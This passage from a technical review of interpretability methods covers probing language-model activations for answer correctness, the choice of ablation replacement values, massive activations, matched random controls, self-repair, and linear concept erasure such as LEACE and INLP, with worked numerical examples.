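| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.95 |

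Every model does best with two to eight PLS directions and worse with 32. Cho and colleagues take this decline as evidence that correctness is low-dimensional. They argue that if it were spread over many directions, adding more would do no harm.

That argument overlooks overfitting. PLS chooses each direction by its fit to the training labels, and with thousands of coordinates and only 817 questions, the later directions can fit chance patterns in the training set. GPT-2's activations could be separated perfectly on the training data (AUROC 1.00), but the probe reached only about 0.8 on new questions. Later directions can therefore lower the test score even if they contain some real signal.

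The last column supports the same conclusion. In nine of the 11 models, the probe on all the coordinates beats the best PLS result by 0.02 to 0.07. If everything outside the small subspace were noise, the full probe should not have this advantage. But another table in the paper gives lower scores for its linear probes, and a classifier in eight PLS dimensions beats them in eight of nine models, so the paper doesn't settle which is better. The results of Lee and colleagues favour the full probe with a strong L2 penalty.

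The best number of directions is also not precise. In a separate sweep on Qwen2 7B, the score on TruthfulQA peaked at 12 directions instead of 5, although scores from 8 to 16 directions were within noise. The peak was at 3 for science questions, 5 for claims to verify and 2 for commonsense questions. The choice of layer matters far more. In one model, the AUROC with five directions rose from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 23. Going from one direction to five at layer 23 raised it only from 0.86 to 0.92.

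A small subspace does help when the probe is applied to another dataset. Cho and colleagues trained probes for Qwen2 7B on TruthfulQA alone. Using five PLS directions instead of all 3,584 coordinates raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions, from 0.47 to 0.61 on commonsense questions and from 0.69 to 0.79 on claims. The full probe had probably learned more features specific to TruthfulQA.

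### Two class averages as a classifier

Inside the PLS subspace, Cho and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a simpler rule: find the average of each class, called its centroid, and assign a new activation to the closer one. This rule is linear, because

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2h·(μ₁ − μ₀) + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

Only the first term on the right depends on h, so comparing the distances is equivalent to using a difference-of-means probe with a cut-off halfway between the centroids.

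In eight PLS dimensions, the centroid rule came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe in all nine models tested, and usually did slightly better. More flexible rules helped little or not at all. On Qwen2 7B, the centroid rule had an AUROC of 0.913. Allowing the classes to have different covariances raised this to 0.921, while using two or three centroids per class lowered it to 0.886 and 0.897, respectively. Cho and colleagues conclude that each class forms a single cluster and that the classes differ mainly in their averages.

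Much of the fitting to the labels happens before the centroid rule is applied, because PLS uses them to choose the subspace. Without PLS, the centroid rule on standardised coordinates scored 0.72 to 0.91, which is 0.034 to 0.081 lower than with PLS. Without standardising either, the score fell from 0.719 to 0.469 on the smallest GPT-2, probably because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the distances, as coordinate A would in the four-coordinate example. On the larger models, the score fell by less than 0.02.

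The centroid rule needs few labels because averages are easy to estimate. With 25 labelled examples, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2 and 0.78 on Qwen2 7B, and with 100 it reached 0.76 and 0.87. A probe trained in the same subspace did about as well with so few labels and slightly worse on Qwen2 7B with 200 or more. The paper reports that 25 examples recover 90 percent of GPT-2's full AUROC, but the figure is about 70 percent when measured above the chance level of 0.5.

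A full covariance correction did badly in these experiments. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the S⁻¹δ formula, scored 0.549 on GPT-2, compared with 0.719 for the first PLS direction. Lee and colleagues' result with a stabilised estimate of S suggests that the cause is noise in estimating S. Cho and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the two methods maximising different quantities, but S⁻¹δ is the better direction when S is known.

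All of these scores come from supplied answers. Cho and colleagues also tested the subspace on answers that the model chose itself, using Qwen2 7B and multiple-choice commonsense questions, where they could grade each answer exactly. The centroid rule in five PLS dimensions had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. The few directions that separate right answers from wrong in a prepared dataset are therefore a much weaker guide to the model's own mistakes. An ablation meant to change how the model answers would need directions tested on those mistakes.

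## Removing dimensions from the running model

An ablation overwrites part of the activation while the model runs, so it can test whether the model uses the coordinates or directions that a probe reads. The result depends on the replacement values, the behaviour measured, and the other ablations used for comparison.

### Where to intervene and for how long

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the tensor. It can be the residual stream after some layer, a set of MLP neurons, or the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention).
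2. Choose the token positions, such as the last token of the question or every token.
3. Choose one layer or several.
4. Choose the duration, from a single token to the whole answer.
5. Overwrite the chosen values and let the rest of the computation run as usual.
6. Compare the model's behaviour with that of the intact model on the same inputs.

The first three choices determine how much information the ablation removes. Overwriting a residual-stream coordinate after layer 14 removes what the first 14 layers wrote to it, while ablating one head removes only that head's contribution. But the first 14 layers have already read the old value, and layer 15 can write to the coordinate again. If the researcher overwrites only the last token of the question, later tokens can still get the same information from other positions through attention. Overwriting the coordinate at every position and layer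 prevents all of this, but it also disturbs the model far more. A sensible first test ablates only the layer and token where the probe was accurate, and later tests include more layers and tokens.

### What to write in its place

There are three common ways to overwrite a coordinate hᵢ:

- Zeroing: hᵢ ← 0
- Mean replacement: hᵢ ← μᵢ, the average of the coordinate over a reference set
- Resampling: hᵢ ← hᵢ(x′), the value of the coordinate on another input x′

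To remove a direction, the researcher projects it out. For a unit vector w, the rule is:

h ← h − (h·w)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), then h·w = 7, and the new activation is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with w is 0. The same is true for every input after the subtraction, so a probe that reads only w now gives them all the same score. To remove several directions, the researcher makes them perpendicular to each other and then subtracts each component in turn.

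Projection is zeroing in rotated axes, because it sets the component along w to zero. The version that corresponds to mean replacement keeps the average component:

h ← h − ((h − μ)·w)w

Resampling also removes the information, because a value drawn at random from another input doesn't depend on the current one. But it can add false information. If half of the replacement inputs are correct cases, about half of the overwritten cases receive a value from the opposite class, which can cause errors in later layers.

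### Why zeroing can break a model

Suppose a coordinate has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 1. The typical (root-mean-square) change under each method is:

| Replacement | Typical change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50 |
| Value from another input | 1.4 |
| Mean | 1 |

Suppose the coordinate averages 50.25 for correct answers and 49.75 for incorrect ones. Mean replacement removes this half-unit difference and changes little else. Zeroing removes both the difference and a constant of 50 that was present throughout training. Later layers may depend on the constant even if they don't use the difference, so zeroing can impair a model's performance even though it never used the correctness signal.

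Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Take an input and a partner from the opposite class, with values a and a′. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. Overwriting the coordinate with v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is 1 if the value is unchanged, 0 if it moves to the midpoint, and −1 if it moves to the partner's value. For a correct case at 50.25 with a partner at 49.75, zeroing gives a dose of −200, which puts the new value on the incorrect side of the midpoint, 200 times as far from it as the partner's value. Zeroing also sets incorrect cases to 0. If low values act as an error signal in later layers, zeroing therefore produces a very large error signal on every question, when the aim was to remove the signal.

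Mean replacement is safer but not always neutral. Ahmad and colleagues applied the formula to neurons that carry much of the true-or-false verdict in four models. Replacing values with the mean gave a dose near zero on average, but its magnitude reached 5.1 for some pairs because the formula divides by the difference between the two values, which was very small for those pairs.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it in a state that it never met in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's output least:

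a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_a(x), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the normal output, M_a(x) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses for different constants.

They tested the method on the smallest GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zeroing, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean replacement. All four methods remove the same information, so the extra damage from the other three is spoofing. These components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but for a single coordinate the best constant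 has less room to improve on the mean.

### Very large coordinates

Some coordinates in real models are more extreme than the one with a mean of 50. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few values thousands of times larger than the median. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The larger one averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In Llama 2 13B, the largest averages −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15, so setting it to zero moves it about 87 standard deviations from its mean.

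When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed these values at a single layer of Llama 2 7B, at most four per text, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting them to their means instead left accuracy at 68.94 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did not reduce accuracy. The model therefore depends on the means of these values, but its accuracy on these benchmarks hardly depends on how they vary between inputs. A researcher who used only zeroing, with ordinary coordinates as the control, would have wrongly concluded that the model needs the information in these coordinates.

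Part of the damage comes from the normalisation step before each read, which divides the activation by its length:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

Consider a residual-stream vector with 4,096 coordinates, one at 2,500 and the rest at about 0.5. Its length is about 2,500, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.013. Zeroing the large coordinate reduces the length to 32, and normalisation then scales the ordinary coordinates to 1.0. The next layer therefore receives values 78 times larger in all the remaining coordinates.

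*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
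| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing breaks some models and barely affects others, even within one family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which ones would break, so a harmless result in one model doesn't justify using zeroing in another.

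The result also depends on which token positions the researcher ablates. A correctness probe usually reads the last token of the question, where these coordinates may have ordinary values. Ablating the same coordinates at every position also changes the first token, which comes before the question and so cannot hold any information about whether the model will answer correctly. Overwriting the coordinates there can still wreck the output.

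*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, an MLP near the start writes the values and one near the end cancels them by writing the opposite values, which explains why they last through so many layers. If a researcher deletes a value in between and the late MLP still writes its correction, the coordinate ends up with a large value of the opposite sign.

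In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found five to ten very large coordinates in each of four models. They report that later layers keep writing to these coordinates but are largely "blind" to them when reading. The blindness is only partial. In a Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters, the matrices that select what attention copies gave a typical large coordinate about a third of the average squared weight, even in the layer that read it least. Because the coordinate's value is hundreds of times the usual size, it is still a large input even at this lower weight.

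The coordinates are also hard to remove through training. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that in models with a separate, protected channel for the answer, the large values reappeared inside that channel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation and suppressed the large values without hurting performance, but researchers who probe existing models have to work with the coordinates those models already have.

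### Which behaviour to measure

Accuracy is often the wrong thing to measure after an ablation, though it is the easiest. A model can solve a problem without estimating whether its answer is right, so if accuracy falls, the ablation may have damaged the arithmetic or the recall of facts. A correctness signal should matter more for behaviour that depends on it, such as declining to answer, hedging, checking an answer or deciding to stop.

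Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly when the prompt forces it to answer. When it is allowed to decline, it declines 30 of those 600 questions and 160 of the other 400. The table compares two possible results of an ablation, with the questions still grouped by whether the intact model answered them correctly.

| Measure | Intact model | Signal removed | Problem-solving damaged |
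|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Declines questions it had right | 5% | 19% | 5% |
| Declines questions it had wrong | 40% | 19% | 40% |

In the second column of results, the model still declines 190 questions, but it no longer selects the ones it would get wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers falls from 70 to 60 percent, although its ability to answer hasn't changed. The overall rate of declining doesn't show this effect, and accuracy on answered questions doesn't distinguish it from a loss of problem-solving ability, so the researcher needs the forced answers and the two separate rates.

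The distinction is less clear for models that check their own work. If such a model uses a correctness signal to decide when to try again, removing the signal lowers accuracy because the model can no longer use it to make that decision. The number of retries after wrong first answers would then measure the effect more directly than the final score.

With reasoning models, the result also depends on which tokens are used to measure the effect of a removal. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked attention heads by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss, once using the loss on the final answer and once using the loss on the reasoning. The reasoning usually states the answer before the model repeats it at the end, so the loss on the final answer was close to zero and was a poor measure of what the reasoning needed.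 When Mishra removed the lowest-ranked heads from two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the answer-based ranking left accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than the reasoning-based one. Someone testing a correctness signal could make the same mistake by removing it after the model has written its answer and then checking whether the model can copy that answer.

### What a random control has to match

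Deleting any part of a model can do harm, so the effect of removing the selected coordinates means little without a comparison. The usual control removes the same number of random coordinates from the same layer. Equal numbers aren't enough, because the size of the disturbance depends on the values. For a set of coordinates with means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, the average squared change to the activation is:

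- with mean replacement: Σ σᵢ²
- with zeroing: Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ²)

Suppose the selected set has ten coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one has a mean of 50 while the rest have a mean of 0. Zeroing the set moves the activation by a squared distance of 2,510 on average, compared with 10 for a set with the same standard deviations whose means are all 0. A control for zeroing must therefore match both magnitude and variance.

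The same problem arises with directions. Removing the variation along w changes the activations by an average squared amount of wᵀSw, where S is their covariance matrix. Probe directions often lie where activations vary a lot, so removing a random direction usually disturbs the model less. The researcher can draw many random directions and keep those whose variance is similar to the probe direction's.

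McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) show in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a poorly matched control can mislead. They enlarged the largest coordinate of a small model and continued training, which removed 73 percent of the excess. When they instead scaled the 16 largest coordinates together, with the same effect on the activation's overall size, training removed 71 percent, so the correction did not appear specific to the largest coordinate. It had seemed specific when the only comparison was a small random coordinate, which training pulled back much less.

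A good match doesn't always exist. In a fully trained Pythia model with 410 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues found a 17-fold gap between the leading coordinates and the rest. In such cases, researchers can match the size of the disturbance using random directions, or replace each coordinate with its mean so that the large average has no effect. They also have to build a new control for each model, since the three largest coordinates did not overlap across three training runs of this Pythia model.

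The effect of one random removal is a poor guide to the effects of others. In a preliminary test on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, Mishra ablated the head that the answer-based ranking had put first, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 68.8 to 1.4 percent. Ablating each of three random heads from early layers changed accuracy by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. The largest of these drops was about two-thirds as large as the target head's. Had the draw missed that head, the random heads would have looked harmless. If one early head in 20 is this important, three random draws miss all such heads 86 percent of the time, and 20 draws miss them 36 percent of the time.

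A simple test counts how many random sets do at least as much damage as the selected one:

p = (1 + number of random sets at least as damaging) / (1 + number of random sets)

With three random sets, p can't be lower than 0.25, however large the effect of the selected set. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 sets, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Mishra draws no conclusion from the three heads and recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers. The individual results are more informative than their average, which here was 14.9 points and was not close to any of the three.

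Mishra also calls for measuring the share of answers that keep a readable format, because an ablated model may solve the problem but fail to state the answer in the expected form, or may repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. When Mishra removed heads by the answer-based ranking, the share of readable answers fell to between 56 and 64 percent. With the reasoning-based ranking, it stayed above 97 percent, so most of the lost accuracy in that case came from worse reasoning.

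Another check is to test the ablated model on unrelated tasks. If removing a supposed correctness signal also makes the model worse at continuing a news story, the damage is probably general. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much their ablations changed next-word probabilities on unrelated text. Ablating the heads they had selected for the name-completion task changed these probabilities less than ablating random heads did (0.14 against 0.24 on a standard measure of divergence).

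Gong and colleagues also use an unusually strict random control. They look for backup heads, which take over when three main heads fail. To check that the backups respond to those three in particular, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the model. On new prompts, removing the main heads identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.94. Removing the matched sets gave 0.40 on average, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result.

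Experiments that test coordinates one at a time still need group controls. In Mishra's 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ablating one MLP neuron typically had a smaller effect than rounding error. The individual effects also did not sum to the effect of ablating the neurons together. They summed to a decrease in loss in all 50 groups of 100 neurons, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them.

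### Brief removals as a diagnostic

Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, used ablation to decide when a reasoning model can stop. Such models often continue long after they have stated an answer. Qi and Jiang measured the stop margin, which is the score of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest score of any other token.

They first looked for coordinates whose removal raised the stop margin after a correct answer but did not make the answer itself harder to produce. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, they chose 32 in each of the last eight layers. These are neurons inside the MLPs, so the experiment does not test residual-stream coordinates directly. Once the model has stated an answer, the procedure runs as follows:

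1. If the stop margin is already zero or higher, stop and return the answer.
2. Otherwise, zero the 256 selected coordinates for one token and record the stop margin.
3. Do the same with two random sets, matched by layer and number.
4. Stop if the selected set gives a margin at least 6 higher than either random set, and neither random set moved the margin by more than 0.75.
5. If not, discard the altered computation and continue from the saved, untouched state.

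The second condition in step 4 requires that removing the random sets moves the margin only a little. If random removals move it a lot, the model is sensitive to any disturbance at that point, and we can't interpret its response to removing the selected set.

On 512 attempts at problems from MATH, this saved 2.60 percent of the reasoning computation, after counting the computation used by the tests. All 428 attempts that would have ended correctly still did, and six that would have been wrong ended correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, a stricter version with a 1.7-billion-parameter model saved 1.145 percent.

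The response to the ablation did not predict whether the answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, its AUROC for correctness was 0.502, and 71 of the 190 answers that the procedure accepted were wrong. With nothing removed, the model's preference for its chosen option over the alternatives reached an AUROC of 0.665. The selected coordinates affect stopping much more than random ones do, by about 8 points of stop margin on average, but the size of the effect reflects how settled the answer is, even when that answer is wrong.

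Lasting changes based on the same kind of analysis did not work. One set of permanent weight edits saved 173 tokens per problem on 128 problems, but only 18 on a further 512, with an interval that included zero. Qi and Jiang suggest that the same coordinates may support needless repetition at one moment and useful checking at another. If so, ablating them for a whole answer can give a different result from ablating them for a single token.

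### Compensation by later layers

When an ablation changes nothing, the model may still have been using what the researcher removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated for part of the effect.

Gong and colleagues measured a clear case of heads compensating for removed ones in the smallest GPT-2. Three heads play a large part in choosing the right name in the name-completion task. Removing them reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An experiment that removed only the three main heads would have greatly underestimated their importance.

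Normalisation can compensate for an ablation even without backup heads. If the ablation makes the activation shorter, the next normalisation step divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024) estimate in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount varies widely. This rescaling does not explain the backup heads, which stood out even more clearly when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed at its normal value.

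Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation involves no reaction to the damage. In their account, a later neuron or direction r contributes to the verdict according to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is the dose of the earlier signal, own_r is neuron r's contribution when that signal is neutral, and γ_r is a fixed slope. Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −1.5. In the intact model, where λ = 1, the contribution is −0.5, so r counts against the verdict. After an ablation neutralizes the signal, the contribution rises to 1. The neuron appears to compensate for the ablation, but its contribution rose only because the signal it had been counteracting is gone.

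Of 81 later directions in four models, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted the effects of doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. They had chosen the directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the share of negative slopes may be different for other directions. In the name-completion task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out backups that become active only after damage.

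On either account, if a behaviour survives an ablation, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the deleted signal. A researcher can also ablate the likely backups, with random sets of the same size as a control, or hold later components at their outputs from the intact run so that they cannot compensate. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backups fixed in this way, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. But the saved outputs may carry the deleted signal, because the components computed them while it was still present. The behaviour may also survive simply because the ablation left the same information in other coordinates.

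## Testing whether the information was removed

An ablation can test whether a model needs some information only if it makes that information unavailable. Projecting out a probe's direction stops that probe from working, but a new probe trained on the altered activations may still predict the label. We call training this new probe the refit check. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) ran this check on small sequence models and found that the new probe almost always did as well as the old one.

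### Why deleting the probe's direction can fail

Jiang gives a minimal example in which an activation has two coordinates that both hold the label y, so h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers read the first coordinate, its behaviour collapses although y is still available. If they read the second, its behaviour stays the same even if the model depends on y, so neither result shows whether it does.

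The example works only because the probe gives no weight to one of two identical copies. A probe trained with an L2 penalty would weight them equally, and projecting out its direction, (1, 1), would turn (y, y) into (0, 0).

Noise is a more general reason for the failure. Suppose the average activations of correct and incorrect answers differ by δ = (1, 1). Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. The formula S⁻¹δ gives the best probe weights of (1, 1/4), which point the same way as (4, 1). The probe relies mostly on the first coordinate because it is less noisy. The distance between the class averages along this direction, in standard deviations, is

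r = √(δᵀS⁻¹δ) = √(1 + 1/4) = 1.12

Projecting out (4, 1) leaves only the perpendicular direction, (1, −4). The class averages differ by 1 − 4 = −3 along it, and the variance is 1 + 16 × 4 = 65, so the separation is now

r = 3/√65 = 0.37

With normally distributed noise, the AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.60, which is still above chance. If the researcher projects out the mean difference (1, 1) instead, the remaining direction is (1, −1), along which the class averages differ by 1 − 1 = 0. A new linear probe then can't separate the classes better than chance.

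The coordinates of real activations are correlated and unequally noisy, so a well-trained probe usually points in a different direction from the mean difference. The better the probe corrects for noise, the further its direction can be from the one a researcher would have to delete.

The meaning of an ablation result therefore depends on the refit check:

| New probe on the ablated activations | Behaviour suffers more than under matched controls | Behaviour does not change |
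|---|---|---|
| Still predicts the label | The model relies on what was deleted, but may not need the information | No conclusion about necessity |
| At chance | Evidence that the behaviour needs the information in linear form at this layer | Evidence that it does not |

### The one direction that erases a yes-or-no label

Linear erasure succeeds when no linear predictor of the class can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that this happens exactly when the classes have the same average activation.

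The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For any linear score and convex loss, such as the logistic regression loss, replacing every score with the average for its class cannot raise the expected loss. If the classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, so the predictor does no better than one that gives every input the same score.

With a yes-or-no label, the averages differ along a single direction, δ. Projecting out δ makes them equal, however many coordinates the activation has. The subtitle of Jiang's paper, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", is right about probe directions but too broad as a statement about all directions. Jiang deletes the probe's direction, S⁻¹δ, while the theorem concerns δ.

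LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no label, its formula reduces to

h ← h − δ (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ), where w = S⁻¹δ

and μ is the overall average. The probe direction w determines how far each activation moves, and δ determines which way. Projecting out w also gives every activation the same probe score, but it moves the activations along w, which does not bring the class averages together.

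In an example from Belrose and colleagues, one class has activations at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class means differ only in the second coordinate, so setting it to zero erases the label, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE also erases the label, but it replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first. The average squared change is then only 1, because the first coordinate predicts part of the second. A probe with weights (−1, 1) separates the original classes perfectly, but after its direction is projected out, another linear probe can still reach an AUROC of 0.75.

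### What can survive linear erasure

The guarantee holds for the examples used to compute the averages. On new examples, an error in the estimate of δ leaves some of the signal behind. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent, equally noisy coordinates, and the true class averages are 2 standard deviations apart. A difference-of-means probe trained on 400 examples per class would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on new examples. After deleting its direction, a new probe trained on 400 fresh examples per class would still reach about 0.69. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes δ easier to estimate, but studies of correctness often have only a few hundred questions. The refit check therefore needs examples that were not used to fit the eraser, because the new probe would automatically fail on the original ones.

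*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when correct and incorrect answers have the same average score. Suppose three quarters of correct answers score 1, the rest score −3, and all incorrect answers score 0. Both classes average 0, but a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one 75 percent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The paper also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group. Suppose correct answers raise a coordinate by 1 on trivia and lower it by 1 on science questions. In an even mixture of the two, the coordinate has the same average for correct and incorrect answers, so the eraser does not change it, and a probe trained only on trivia would still work. This could happen with real correctness data, since the TruthfulQA direction that Cho and colleagues found ranked incorrect answers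 above correct ones on HaluEval. Refitting a probe on each topic separately after erasure would reveal the problem.

Nonlinear information can survive as well. In the arithmetic example, an activation encodes the model's digit and the true digit separately, and the answer is right when they match. If every digit is equally common among right and wrong answers, the class averages are already equal and LEACE removes nothing, but an MLP could still detect whether the digits match. Refitting with a small neural network can catch some of these cases. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information unless researchers know in detail how the data are generated.

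An eraser can also remove too much. If the model gets hard questions wrong more often, the average activations for correct and incorrect answers differ partly because of difficulty. Equalising those averages then also removes the linear information about difficulty that correlates with correctness, and losing it might be what changes the model's behaviour. A newer eraser, SPLINCE, preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label that the researcher chooses. With difficulty as that label, SPLINCE could in principle help separate the two effects, but only to the extent that difficulty and correctness differ.

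### Iterative nullspace projection

Before LEACE, the standard way to remove a label was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020 for removing bias from text representations. It works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
2. Project its direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and project out its direction too.
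4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The directions from all the rounds span a subspace, which the researcher deletes from the running model. With more than two classes, each round can remove several directions. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, INLP first removes (4, 1) and needs a second round to remove (1, −4). Together, the two rounds delete the whole activation, whereas projecting out (1, 1) would have erased the label and kept one of the activation's two dimensions. The number of rounds therefore does not measure how many dimensions the signal occupies.

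In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what information a model relies on. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The intact model was right 94 percent of the time.

Erasing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) required removing 264 directions and lowered word-prediction accuracy to 61.9 percent, compared with 89.7 percent after removing as many random directions. A probe could detect whether a word starts a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, but erasing this property left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2 percent. The last step of word prediction therefore did not need this information in linear form, though earlier layers may still have used it.

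Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from losing the property. They gave the model the erased property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent. For grammatical role (such as subject or object), it recovered only to 73.8 percent, so the erasure, which removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, had removed other information too. A similar control for correctness would give the model a reliable correctness label after the erasure and check whether it again declines the questions it should.

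### How the eraser changes the conclusion

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests with erasure methods that change the representations less. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average representation of the other classes to the average representation of that class. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each erasure, with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Before any erasure, its accuracy was 94.1 percent.

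| Eraser | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For grammatical role and fine part of speech, INLP used more than 760 projections and did less damage than random ones, so those two results don't show whether BERT needs that information. Mean projection and LEACE used only 41 to 45 directions, and removing random sets of that size had almost no effect. A new probe performed close to chance after erasure with any of the three methods, but the methods gave very different estimates of the information's importance. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 21 percentage points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The larger drops probably include damage to other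 information.

The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11.

Because later layers can rebuild what an ablation removes, Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the eraser for the first layer, applied it, and ran the altered activations through that layer before fitting the next eraser. Fitting every eraser on the intact model could fail, because each erasure changes what the later layers receive.

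In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no measurable effect. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. In three of the four Pythia models tested, however, LEACE raised the loss above 2.66, the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing grammatical information should not make a model worse than that, so part of the increase probably came from putting the model in an unfamiliar state. LEACE can also lengthen activations, and in some models they grew until the computation failed. Blending LEACE with an ordinary projection fixed this.

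### The refit check in state-tracking models

Jiang compared single-direction ablation with INLP on tasks in which a model has to keep track of a changing state. The probe's label is that state, so these experiments test the method rather than anything about correctness. There were three main tasks:

- In Parity, the model reports after each digit of a binary string whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
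- In S₃, it combines a series of rearrangements of three objects and reports which of the six possible orders results.
- In Dyck-2, it reads two kinds of brackets and reports how many are open, from 0 to 10.

On each task, Jiang trained five types of four-layer model: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which, like recurrent networks, update a running state as they read. Each type was trained four times per task, for a total of 60 models. Each activation had 128 coordinates.

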